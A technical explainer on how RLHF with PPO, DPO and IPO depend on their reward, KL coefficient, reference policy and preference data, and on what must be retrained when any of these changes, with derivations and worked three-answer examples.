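# Whether RLHF, DPO and IPO models must be retrained when the objective changes

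## What do these methods optimise, and what counts as a changed objective?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, fit a scoring network to those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Two later methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), train the language model directly on the judgements, without a scoring network. All three methods keep the model close to a frozen earlier version of itself during training.

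A trained model's objective becomes outdated when a company rewrites its safety rules, users turn out to want shorter answers, or a better reward model becomes available. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) states the usual view that post-training by reinforcement learning "has to be redone every time the reward changes". *REAR* (2026) makes the milder claim that adapting a model to particular needs often takes costly data and additional training. Both papers propose ways around retraining, so they present it as a drawback of ordinary practice, not as unavoidable. Judging whether a model must be retrained requires knowing what its training optimises.

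### From human judgements to a score

A language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers borrowed the term "policy" from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here it means a language model, viewed as the distribution π(y|x).

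In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set out the method that later work adopted. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. They had first asked for absolute scores, but people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently. Later work mostly uses preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the person preferred.

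To get from choices to scores, most researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a network that learns such scores from data. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers often start from a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network to minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the labelled pairs, y_w being the preferred response and y_l the other.

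The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the labels cannot determine the scores' overall level. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

### Reward minus distance

If the policy is trained only to maximise its expected score, the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search finds the true optimum. In practice, this collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

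The remedy is a penalty on moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. This is a frozen model, usually the one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and training normally starts from it as well. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio: how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. The divergence averages it over the responses that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The shared objective is then

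J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over training prompts and the policy's own responses, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of distance. A larger β keeps the policy nearer the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold their sentiment model at a KL of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A typical continuation from that model is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable as it was under the reference, which is a factor of roughly 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

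According to the same paper, the KL penalty rewards variety and keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model that has only scored ordinary prose may wrongly score strange prose highly. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task. Labelers judged how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They write that without it, a policy that optimised their sentiment classifier would produce incoherent text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) compares the penalty to an elastic band.

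Krishnamurthy also reads most current alignment methods as versions of this problem that differ in where the reward comes from and how the optimisation runs. DPO aims at the same objective using the preference pairs. IPO keeps the penalty (its papers write τ for β) but replaces the score with the probability that a response wins a comparison. One of Krishnamurthy's own examples, the small open-source project nanochat, is an exception because it trains on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. The formula derived next does not cover that kind of training.

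### The policy that training aims at

The objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a single sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

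The expression in square brackets multiplies the reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Putting π\* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training cannot change the first term. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. This makes π\*, the KL-regularised optimum, the only best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states in an agent's run, so the result is not limited to single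 answers.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

The best policy has a formula, but models are still trained to approximate it because the formula contains Z(x), a sum over every possible response that differs for each prompt x. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even a 24-token continuation has about 10¹¹³ possible forms. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation even with a reward model, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) concludes that the optimum therefore cannot be sampled directly. Writing token by token does not avoid the problem, because choosing the first token with the right probability requires knowing how well all the possible endings after it would score. More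 generally, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that, without further information, the number of possible responses can make such sampling computationally infeasible.

Training avoids computing the sum by searching for network weights whose ordinary token-by-token output comes close to π\*. It may not reach π\*, because the derivation allows π to be any distribution, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to represent the optimum.

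Ziegler and colleagues checked how close PPO came to the optimum, using a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward. They estimated the optimum's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger KL values the estimate would have needed too many samples, because the continuations that receive most of the weight become too rare under the reference model. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so they cannot all have reached the optimum.

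According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. At the same KL, the penalties yield a higher reward model score but no more true reward. This evidence, which dates from early 2023, suggests that when developers stop training can matter about as much as the β they choose, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on β.

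### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a reward r1 scores them (0, 1, 2). With β = 1, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of its reward:

- A: 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.500
- B: 0.3 × e¹ ≈ 0.815
- C: 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478

The sum is Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing by it gives the optimum, about (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). C, the least likely answer before training, becomes the most likely, but A and B together keep almost half of the probability. Two other policies illustrate the trade-off in the objective.

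| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| KL-regularised optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

Always answering C earns the highest reward and the worst total; it does worse than not training at all.

Anyone who has both the optimal policy and the reference policy can also recover the reward, up to a constant. The log-ratios of the optimum are about (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each minus log Z. For any trained policy, β times its log-ratio is the implicit reward, which is the reward for which that policy would be exactly optimal, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

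### What can change

The optimum depends on the reward, β and the reference policy. In practice, the reward can change in more than one way, because it comes from labels and is often a mixture.

The clearest case of a changed objective is a new reward. Ziegler and colleagues used two rewards for what sounds like one goal, positive continuations of a story. One was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the other came from 5,000 human comparisons. The resulting models differed enough that labelers preferred the output of the model trained on human comparisons in 77% of contexts.

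New labels can change the objective even when the training code stays the same. For summaries, the same team told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. A developer who wanted summaries in fresh words would have to change the instructions and collect new labels. Changing the labelers could also change the objective. On four-way choices, where chance agreement is 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their contractors only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. RLHF uses new labels to train a new reward model, whereas DPO and IPO use them directly in the training loss.

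Often the reward is a weighted sum, and only the weights change. A tutoring service might score answers for correctness and brevity, count them equally at first, and later decide that correctness should count four times as much as brevity. This changes the total reward without changing either scorer. *REAR* treats adaptation to a user similarly. It splits the reward into a part about the question and a part about the user's stated preferences, and changes their proportions.

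Changing β keeps the ranking of the answers but changes how strongly the policy follows it. In the example with r1, halving β to 0.5 moves the optimum to about (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), and doubling it to 2 gives (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), which barely favours C. Nobody knows the best value beforehand, so developers try several. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes the existing practice in image generation as aligning a pretrained model at multiple strengths and keeping the best, which requires a training run for each value.

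Finally, the reference can change, typically because a developer has a newer model to build on. If the new reference gave the three answers probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the same r1 and β = 1 would lead to about (0.042, 0.173, 0.784). When Ziegler and colleagues changed the reference to a model that had already had supervised training on summaries, whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news. This doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because in their online runs they gathered labels on each model's own output as it trained.

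The reference also limits the effect of any reward. If the reference assigned C a probability of 0.001, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.399, the optimum for r1 would still produce C in fewer than 1 in 200 answers. If the reference assigned C a probability of zero, the optimum would never produce it.

### What "retrain" can mean

Someone who asks whether a model must be retrained after one of these changes may be asking whether the optimum moves, whether the model's weights need updating, or whether training has to start over. The answers can differ for the same change.

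Some changes to the objective leave the optimal policy the same. Replacing the rewards (0, 1, 2) with (5, 6, 7) multiplies Z and every term in it by the same factor, so the policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any two rewards that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Doubling both the reward and β also changes nothing, because only their ratio appears in the formula. New labels leave the optimum unchanged too if they lead to the same fitted scores. Most changes a developer would want to make do move the optimum, but the formula gives the new one in terms of quantities the developer may already have.

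The weights can stay fixed even when the optimum moves. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, and training is only one such method. Another is to leave the model alone and correct its output, most simply by discarding bad samples and drawing again. In the three-answer example, drawing from the reference and accepting each answer with probability exp(r1 − 2) takes fewer than three draws on average to produce an answer distributed exactly as the optimum requires. Real responses can require an enormous number of draws, so practical methods approximate. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) approximates the optimum for a new β during generation instead of training another model. These corrections take extra computation for each answer.

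If the weights do have to change, full retraining starts from the reference policy, while continued training starts from the current one, which already reflects the old objective. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys continued training, which it calls continual alignment when the aim is to follow drifting preferences and safety constraints, and stresses the risk that a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The formula for π\* does not include a starting point, so a perfect optimiser with the same reward, β and reference would reach the same policy from either place. Real optimisers stop before reaching that policy, so the starting point can affect the result.

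Hamidieh and colleagues make a weaker and a stronger claim about retraining. In the introduction, they write that post-training is "redone" whenever the reward changes, which could mean training the existing model further. In the abstract, they write that it "has to be run from scratch", which is true only if nothing in the existing model is worth starting from.

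## How does PPO training depend on its reward model?

RLHF with PPO uses several networks, and the reward affects only some of them. How much of a trained system can be kept when the reward changes depends on which parts the old reward shaped. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and documents each stage. Most of the numbers in the next two subsections come from that pipeline.

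### From example summaries to a reward model

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 posts with human summaries. The resulting model is both the policy's starting point and the reference model.

The second stage trains the reward model, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, on 92,858 labelled comparisons. The network outputs a number at every token, but training uses only the one at the end-of-summary token, so the others are meaningless. On held-out comparisons, the reward model's scores matched the human label 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. Those comparisons included many pairings of summary-writing systems that were absent from the training data, so these figures partly reflect how well the scores generalize to unfamiliar text.

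### The training loop

PPO then repeats the following cycle until the policy has written a million summaries.

1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 prompts. A sampled answer is called a rollout.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score. An answer with no end token has no valid score, so it gets a fixed −1.
3. At every token, the program subtracts β times that token's log-ratio. Over a whole answer, these penalties add up to β times the answer's log-ratio. As *Back to Basics* (2024) describes it, only the end token carries a score, and all the others carry just the KL penalty.
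4. A value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The program works out an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went than the value network predicted.
6. The policy's weights change so as to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The value network trains at the same time, towards the rewards that actually arrived.

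*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives the usual formula for the advantage. If r_t is the reward at token t and V_t is the prediction before that token, the surprise at one token is δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t. The advantage adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, with λ = 0.95

The update limits how far any token can move. Let ρ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

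min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function holds ρ between its two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch and then sampled a new one. The clip limits movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference.

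### What a new reward makes out of date

A PPO run therefore involves four networks, although Huang and colleagues put the number in GPU memory at three to four.

| Component | Where the old reward enters | After the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | It is the reward | Replace it |
| Policy | Every update | Out of date, but usable as a starting point |
| Value network | Its predictions of future reward | Out of date |
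| Stored rollouts | Their scores and advantages | Text can be scored again while the policy is still close to the one that wrote it |
| Reference policy | Nowhere | Keep it |
| Prompts | Nowhere | Keep them |

In the three-answer example, an old value network produces the wrong advantages after the reward changes. At the optimum for r1, where β = 1, each answer's reward minus its log-ratio is 1.03. A well-trained value network predicts 1.03, so every advantage is zero and training stops. If the reward is then reversed to (2, 1, 0), the same policy's average reward after the penalty is only 0.33, but the value network still predicts 1.03. It gives answers A, B and C advantages of 2.0, 0 and −2.0, when the correct ones are 2.7, 0.7 and −1.3. Answer B is better than the policy's average, but its advantage of 0 does not directly raise its probability.

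In this one-step case, the error only adds noise, because a wrong baseline does not change the average update. In longer answers with λ below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later tokens, so errors in those predictions can push the update in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues normalize the advantages in each batch to an average of zero, which removes an error shared by the whole batch but not one that varies between prompts.

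Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reset the value network and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients whenever they changed the reward model. After a reset, the value network's errors stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples, which they suggest is why very frequent changes of reward model worked badly. Huang and colleagues initialise the value network from the reward model, so a new reward model is also a starting point for the new value network.

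Changing β, the reference or the weights between several rewards leaves the scorers usable, but it makes the value network's predictions wrong.

### Using a scorer that already exists

A new reward does not always require new human labels. PPO needs only one number for each finished answer and never computes a gradient through the scorer, so the scorer can be any program. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the reward for mathematics problems depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes the training of a science and mathematics model, multiplies an accuracy score by a format score. Developers need new labels only when no existing checker or downloadable reward model measures what they now want.

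A new reward model may still need a new β, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, and reward models differ in scale. In Huang and colleagues' reward models, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 1.4 to 1.9 across three model sizes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not runs with smaller ones.

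### Why the reward model goes out of date too

The reward model also depends on the policy, because it learns from answers that some earlier policy wrote, and training moves the policy away from those answers. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, the policy ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the reference. Both runs scored higher than the others on the training objective, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces.

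More labels of the same kind may not solve this. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model of limited capacity cannot score every answer accurately, and that the best fit for the SFT model's answers generally differs from the best fit for the current policy's answers. Adding comparisons of SFT answers brings the reward model closer to the best fit for those answers. So even with unlimited labels and training, RLHF may miss the best policy. This assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption for real preferences.

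Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a bound on the damage. They compare a trained policy's measured objective, estimated from n prompts with K answers each, with its true objective under the reward that people really have in mind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ℓ is an answer's log-ratio, which many programs cut off at ±τ to avoid extreme values. (This is a separate device from PPO's clip.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

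(1 + 2βτ)·[√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK)] + C·√L + β·E|ℓ − ℓ_cut|

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts and answers. The last term is the distortion from cutting off the log-ratios. The middle term is the one that concerns the reward model. L is its mean squared error on the kind of answers it trained on, and C measures how far the policy has moved from them:

C = √(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the average, over the reward model's training distribution, of the squared ratio between the new and old probabilities

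Only a more accurate reward model, or labels on answers closer to what the policy now writes, will reduce the middle term. Further sampling will not. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for the changed policy, so a reward model can become unreliable just because users begin to ask different things. A second theorem covers policies chosen after looking at the data. For example, picking the best of M saved checkpoints adds a log M term inside the sampling error.

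In the three-answer example, C is 1.32 for the optimal policy and 2.24 for a policy that always gives answer C, which fits the idea that the KL penalty protects the reward model's accuracy. For real language models, the bound helps explain what makes the error grow but is too loose to usefully predict its size. C is always at least e^(KL/2), so it is at least 148 at the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used. The error in a reward between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative at that distance only if the reward model's typical error is below 0.7%.

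### Retraining the reward model on old labels

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy would address the problem directly, but it is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), trains the policy for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model, and repeats. In the retraining, each old comparison counts in proportion to how much likelier its two answers have become:

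w = [π_now(y_w)·π_now(y_l)] / [π_SFT(y_w)·π_SFT(y_l)]

In principle, this lets the old data substitute for data from the current policy. In each round, the method also uses the latest policy as the KL reference instead of the SFT model, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate on that policy's outputs.

The team used a large existing reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training data and to judge the final answers against reference answers.

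| Task and model | Standard RLHF | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several random seeds. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since even DPO reached 64.8% with that model. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate for a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

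It is less clear that correcting the reward model caused the improvement. In a single-seed test, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the moving reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward model. The weights were also nearly equal in practice. Raw weights vary so widely that the team used an adjustment that capped them at 10, then raised them to the power 0.001. No comparison could then count more than about 0.2% above the neutral weight of 1, though one whose answers had become much less likely could lose several per cent.

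Moving the reference by itself weakens the KL penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, the first produces a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and the second multiplies that by exp(r/β) again. Two rounds with the same reward are therefore equivalent to one round with half the β. Ackermann and colleagues recognised this effect and tried PPO with a smaller fixed β, which helped but did not match their method.

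When the objective changes, moving the reference to the old optimum keeps the old reward in effect. If r1 is replaced by its reverse, (2, 1, 0), the two rewards add up to (2, 2, 2), so the new optimum is the original reference, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Keeping the original reference instead gives (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), the optimum for the new reward alone. A developer who wants to replace the old reward rather than add to it should therefore keep the original reference.

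### RLOO and GRPO

Many current recipes have no value network and instead compare several sampled answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) sets out. When the reward changes, the baseline changes with the next batch, so there is no value network to reset. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO also removes the reward's scale, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the advantages. But it makes the effective strength of β differ between prompts, depending on how much the answers' scores vary.

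GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which seems to matter. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that removing the probability ratio ρ from the update while still clipping made almost no difference, but the plain version without clipping collapsed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with only one gradient step per batch, ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

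PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, which changes what the training optimises. For each token, GRPO uses q − 1 − log q, where q is the reference probability divided by the current one. The average of this term is exactly the KL divergence. But Shah and colleagues show that its gradient in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference by minimising, token by token, the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped.

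The target moves as a result. For a one-step choice without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update is zero when

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example this gives (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), against (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) for the usual optimum. The difference is small here, but this form lacks the exponential factor for each reward, so calculations that rely on that factor are only approximate for models trained with GRPO.

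Shah and colleagues also compared the two placements by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Placing the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, worked better than GRPO's version. With β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Two other combinations were unstable or collapsed.

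### Training without the KL term

Some recent recipes drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, calls this common practice and says that it led to neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* gives a different reason for dropping it, which is that the penalty accumulates over tokens and so can discourage long chains of reasoning.

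These recipes mostly use rewards that a program can verify. A check against a known answer stays accurate however far the policy moves, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. A policy trained against a learned reward model may still need the penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still gives as a reason for it that it prevents degenerate answers caused by over-optimising the reward model.

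Even with verifiable rewards, the KL penalty sometimes stabilizes training. When Shah and colleagues trained on answers from out-of-date copies of the policy, as large systems often do to save time, adding a KL term stabilized some runs that were unstable without it. When the copies were up to date, smaller values of β gave better results. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. However, its models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the batch, so the result is little evidence about whether a fixed reference is necessary.

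Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the top-scoring answer, which for r1 is C. When many answers are equally correct, as in mathematics, many policies are optimal, and which one training approaches depends on the starting model and on when the developer stops. The developer then can't recover the reward from the log-ratio against the starting model, because the same reward is compatible with many final policies.

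The penalty also affects how the optimum responds to a changed objective. If the reward for C falls from 2 to 1.5, the optimum with β = 1 shifts, but without the penalty it is still to answer C every time. That changes only when another answer has the highest reward, and the optimum is then to give that answer every time.

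## How do DPO and IPO depend on their preference data?

DPO and IPO train the policy directly on preference pairs, so their objective depends on which responses those pairs contain and how people labelled them. PPO instead takes its reward from a separate scorer, which a developer can replace between runs.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the KL-regularised optimum and solve it for the reward:

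r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is too large a sum to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The policy can therefore replace the reward model in the usual loss for preference labels. Let r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] be the implicit reward of the policy in training. DPO minimises the average, over the labelled pairs, of

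−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) )

This is the reward model's loss with r̂ in place of r. Training needs no scorer, value network or sampling from the policy.

In the three-answer example, people whose preferences follow r1 choose C over B 73% of the time. Over many such labels, the loss is lowest when C's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. For the same reason, B's must be 1 higher than A's. The only policy with both gaps and probabilities that add up to one is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is also the optimum of PPO's objective.

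For a single pair, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ]

The bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The σ factor sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference and every implicit reward is zero. It falls to 0.12 when the policy ranks the pair correctly with an implicit reward gap of 2, and it is 0.88 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. If a developer reverses the label on a pair the policy has already learned with a gap of 2, the factor jumps from 0.12 to 0.88, so further training starts with a strong correction.

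### How a new objective enters

After DPO training, the implicit reward is part of the same weights that hold the model's grammar and knowledge, so a developer can't replace it separately. Changing the reward requires new or relabelled preference pairs, followed by more training.

The labels do not have to come from people. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two film reviews was better. A developer with a new reward model can relabel old pairs in the same way. But if the higher-scoring response always wins, the labels record only the ranking, and a reward gap of 0.1 produces the same label as a gap of 10. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues preserve the size of the gap by counting each pair in both orders, with each order weighted by the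 probability that its preferred response wins.

The labels stay valid if the developer changes β or the reference model. But both appear in r̂, so the developer has to train again on the same pairs.

### When all the labels agree

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) criticize DPO because its KL penalty has less effect as the preference labels approach unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can give that preference a probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then never produces the losing response, however large the KL coefficient.

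Labelers can all choose the same response even when people in general disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the vast majority of preference datasets available at the time used one rater or published only the aggregated result.

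Azar and colleagues tested this with three answers, comparing each pair once, and one answer beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always ended with a policy that gave the winning answer every time, whatever the KL coefficient. In another test, it ended up giving zero probability to an answer that never won. Real language models share weights across millions of prompts and developers stop training early, so the collapse is usually less complete. But the size of a DPO model's implicit reward then depends partly on when training stopped. The implicit reward is therefore better evidence of which response the labels favoured than of how strongly people favoured it.

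Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to the problem because reward models in practice underfit such labels and give finite scores. DPO doesn't train a reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### IPO

To fix the problem, Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives that they call ΨPO:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ

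Here p(y beats y′) is the probability that a person prefers y, μ is the distribution of comparison responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases them by 2.31, compared with 0.41 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

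IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then simply how often it beats a response drawn from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimum has the familiar form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats μ)/τ) / Z

To turn this into a loss, let h(y,y′) be the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′. At the optimum,

h(y,y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] / τ

The dataset contains individual labels, not these win probabilities. But Azar and colleagues prove that the squared error can use the labels directly. If both responses come independently from μ, minimising the average of (h(y,y′) − I/τ)², where I is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, gives the same policy. Each labelled pair counts once in each order, with a target of 1/τ for the winner's margin and 0 for the loser's. Combining the two terms leaves, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

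( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

IPO sets a finite target margin for every label, and overshooting it raises the loss. For example, if the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the labels always favour the first, IPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three values.

### Dependence on the comparison responses

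IPO's reward for a response is its win rate, so it depends on which responses it is compared with. If preferences follow r1 and the comparison responses are drawn equally from A, B and C, the three answers win with probabilities 0.296, 0.5 and 0.704. (A's probability is the average of 0.5 against another A, 0.27 against B and 0.12 against C.) The table shows the win probabilities for two other mixtures. It uses τ = 0.2 because win probabilities vary less than the rewards do, so IPO needs a smaller coefficient to change the policy about as much.

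| Share of A, B, C in μ | Win probabilities | IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.296, 0.500, 0.704 | 0.174, 0.290, 0.536 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.439, 0.662, 0.828 | 0.178, 0.325, 0.497 |
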